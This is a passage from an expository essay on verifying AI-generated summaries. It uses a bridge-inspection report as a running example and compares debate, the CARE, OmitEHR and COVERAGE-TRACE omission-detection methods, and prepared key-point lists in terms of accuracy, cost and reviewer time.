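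This may be because the rule counts a valid critique of a trivial fault as much as a valid critique of a serious one. If one bridge summary misspells "bearing" and another wrongly says that the bearing passed, each has a valid critique against it, and the rule can't separate them. Saunders and colleagues suspected something similar and thought that a model trained to rate the severity of flaws would do better. They also expected debate to help more on tasks where people find direct judgement harder, or make the same mistakes as one another. Their result is a reason to doubt the simplest design with models from 2022, but it is weaker evidence about debate with stronger models or human judges. They describe the results of earlier experiments with human debaters, on film reviews, physics problems and reading passages, as generally mixed.

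Debate is most appealing when the judge can't read the source. Suppose the council officer has time for only two paragraphs. The writer defends the bearing claim by quoting paragraph 6, and the opponent answers with paragraph 31. If a program confirms that both quotations are genuine, the officer can decide in under a minute. But the opponent had to read the report to find paragraph 31, so someone other than the officer still did the reading. This is worthwhile when the opponent is a model, because 17 minutes of the officer's time costs far more than another pass over 5,300 tokens. The officer then relies on the opponent being able to find the withdrawal and having a reason to mention it.

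### Searching from the source

None of these aids tackles omissions systematically, which takes a search that starts from the source.

Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, built such a tool for medical summaries. A small model scores every sentence of the source for importance and for coverage in the summary, and the tool shows the reviewer the sentences that seem important and are probably missing. The researchers set the two cut-offs using documents with labelled omissions, aiming for 95 per cent confidence that the tool would miss, on average, no more than 15 per cent of a document's omissions. This takes at least 19 labelled documents, and if no pair of cut-offs meets the target, the tool shows the reviewer the whole source.

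The tool met its target on all five kinds of document, but the amount of reading left over depended heavily on length:

| Kind of source | Sentences in an average source | Share labelled as omissions | Share shown to the reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Findings of chest X-rays | 8 | 9% | 26% |
| Conversations between doctor and patient | 52 | 11% | 29% |
| Records of a hospital stay | 115 | 49% | 62% |
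| Biomedical articles | 169 | 44% | 72% |
| Notes behind a discharge summary | 359 | 61% | 66% |

For the longer sources, a reviewer who wants this level of safety has to read about two thirds of the text. For the bridge report, that would be about 27 paragraphs, or 11 minutes of reading, which saves only a little time. The share is this high partly because of the labels. A model judged 44 to 61 per cent of the sentences in the long sources to be important and missing, which is more than any short summary could include. With a stricter definition of an omission, the reviewer might have had much less to read.

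The other half of the tool looks for sentences in the summary that the source doesn't support. It flagged only 8 to 24 per cent of the summary's sentences and caught 83 to 95 per cent of the unsupported ones. A summary is short, so the reader has little of it to check even if the tool flags more sentences than it needs to.

In a preliminary study of 75 reviews by clinicians, the tool raised the share of omissions covered during the review from 50.4 to 79.0 per cent, with no increase in time. The share that the clinicians detected themselves rose less, to 60.3 per cent. The 79.0 per cent seems to include omissions that the tool showed them but they didn't detect themselves.

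In *OmitEHR*, Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026) try to avoid asking a language model how important every sentence is. Hospital clinicians have written summaries of patients' stays for decades, and those summaries record what they thought worth including. The researchers took the notes from 5,000 hospital admissions, 2.9 million sentences in total, and had a model label whether each sentence's content appeared in the clinician's summary. They then trained a smaller model to predict the labels. For a new patient, the smaller model ranks the sentences in the notes, and a language model checks only the top 100 against the AI-written summary. Any that the summary doesn't cover become candidate omissions.

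Two clinicians reviewed the ten highest-ranked candidates for each of 25 summaries, without knowing whether they came from this method or from one that used a language model to rate importance:

| | OmitEHR | Language model rates every sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates that at least one clinician confirmed | 141 of 250 (56%) | 83 of 250 (33%) |
| Candidates that both confirmed | 71 (28%) | 17 (7%) |
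| Cost per summary, same model for every call | $0.03 to $0.13 | 5.6 to 6.7 times as much |
| Time per summary | 18 to 20 seconds | 1.6 to 1.7 times as long |

A clinician who reads ten sentences and finds five or six worth acting on has used her time well. But it is unclear how much of OmitEHR's lead comes from ranking sentences by importance more accurately. When the researchers compared the two rankings on 300 sentences that clinicians had labelled, the language model scored slightly higher (0.857 against 0.820, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing), and the difference could be chance. The clinicians also saw a short model-written explanation of each candidate, which may have swayed them. They disagreed on 70 of OmitEHR's 250 candidates. For candidates that at least one clinician rejected, the usual reason was that the information wasn't important enough.

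These figures show how often the tool's alarms were justified. They don't show how many omissions it missed, because that would have meant reading about 580 sentences for every patient. As indirect evidence, the top 100 sentences included only 52 per cent of those whose content was related to the clinician's summary, and the tool never checked the rest for coverage. When the researchers trained the model to look only for content that the clinician's summary stated outright, the figure rose to 78.5 per cent. The model also learns to ignore whatever clinicians habitually leave out, so it might rank a rare but crucial point like the lorry ban low.

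Most of the saving comes from work done in advance. Labelling the 5,000 admissions cost about $678. OmitEHR saves about 13 cents per summary compared with having the cheaper of the two language models rate every sentence, so it recovers that cost after roughly 5,100 summaries, or about 920 when compared with the more expensive model. A hospital can easily reach either number, but the council can't because it has only a few inspection reports a year.

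Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026), in *COVERAGE-TRACE*, skip the question of importance and test only whether a summary covers a given fact. They change that fact in the source and leave everything else alone. Then they measure how likely a language model would be to write the same summary from each version:

Δ = ℓ(summary | original source) − ℓ(summary | altered source)

Here ℓ is the average log-probability the model gives to the summary's tokens. If the summary states the fact, altering that fact in the source should make the summary less likely, so Δ should be clearly positive. In the bridge example, someone could change "ban lorries" in paragraph 18 to "ban buses". The summary mentions neither, so its probability should barely change, and the small Δ would indicate the omission.

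The researchers tested this on 80 pairs of meeting summaries in which one summary kept a fact and the other dropped or blurred it. With up to three alterations per fact, the method gave the summary with the omission a higher omission score than one without it 76 to 83 per cent of the time, depending on the model. The best method that only compared texts reached 64 per cent. When the researchers altered a different fact instead, the result fell almost to chance, so the method does respond to the fact in question.

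It also responds to wording. When the researchers subtracted the effect of rephrasing the fact without changing its meaning, the figure for the version with one alteration fell from between 71 and 78 per cent to between 59 and 62. The two sets of figures cover slightly different pairs, but the drop is large. Much of the signal seems to come from words the summary shares with the source, which are a poor guide when a good summary rephrases the source. Many of the omissions also replaced a precise detail with a vague one, such as "a large share" for "nearly three quarters", and a point missing altogether might be easier or harder to detect.

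The paper doesn't report what the method costs to run. The method needs one pass over the source for the original and one for each alteration, so testing one fact with three alterations takes four passes. Testing one fact from each of the bridge report's 40 paragraphs would take 121 passes, while the writer needed one. The researchers also used extracts of at most 3,500 characters, a small fraction of the bridge report's length. Someone also has to name a fact before the method can test it, and that is most of the difficulty with the lorry ban.

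### A list of key points prepared once

If somebody has to name the important facts anyway, they can write them down and let every later checker use the list. Suppose an engineer reads the bridge report carefully and spends 30 minutes in all producing a list of what the council needs to know. It includes "recommends banning lorries (paragraph 18)" and "load test on north bearing withdrawn, faulty gauge (paragraph 31)". Checking a summary against this list takes 3 minutes instead of 22:

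| Summaries of the report to check | With the list | A new checker reads the report each time | One checker reads it once and remembers it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33 minutes | 22 minutes | 22 minutes |
| 2 | 36 | 44 | 27 |
| 7 | 51 | 154 | 52 |
| 10 | 60 | 220 | 67 |

When different people check the summaries, making the list saves work overall from the second summary on. When one person checks them all in an afternoon, it saves work only from the seventh, because she remembers much of what is on the list. But her memory fades, and someone who has never seen the report can use the list.

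The list shortens all three jobs, but only for the points on it. The second entry combines paragraphs 6 and 31, so nobody has to do that again, and the checker can reject the bearing claim without knowing that paragraph 6 exists. The first entry has her check directly for the lorry ban, and this kind of direct check is the change that most improved the model judges of clinical notes.

If a summary makes a claim that isn't on the list, such as that the engineers found cracks in the piers, she can't tell whether the claim is invented or just too minor to have been listed. She could reject every unlisted claim, which is safe but throws out accurate detail, or search the report for "piers", which brings back some of the work she was trying to avoid.

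A mistake in the list is worse than a mistake in a single check, because it affects every check that uses the list. If the engineer had stopped at paragraph 6 and written "north bearing passed its load test", everyone who used the list would approve the faulty summary and reject any that correctly reported the withdrawal. A list of key points is itself a summary, so it also needs checking before anyone relies on it.

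The council gets only one or two summaries of most reports, so a list that takes an engineer 30 minutes to write would rarely save time overall. The council could ask the engineers who wrote the report to add the list when they finish. They have already done the reading and might need ten minutes, so the list would save time from the first summary (13 minutes against 22). They would have to know who the list was for, because a contractor needs different points than the council does.
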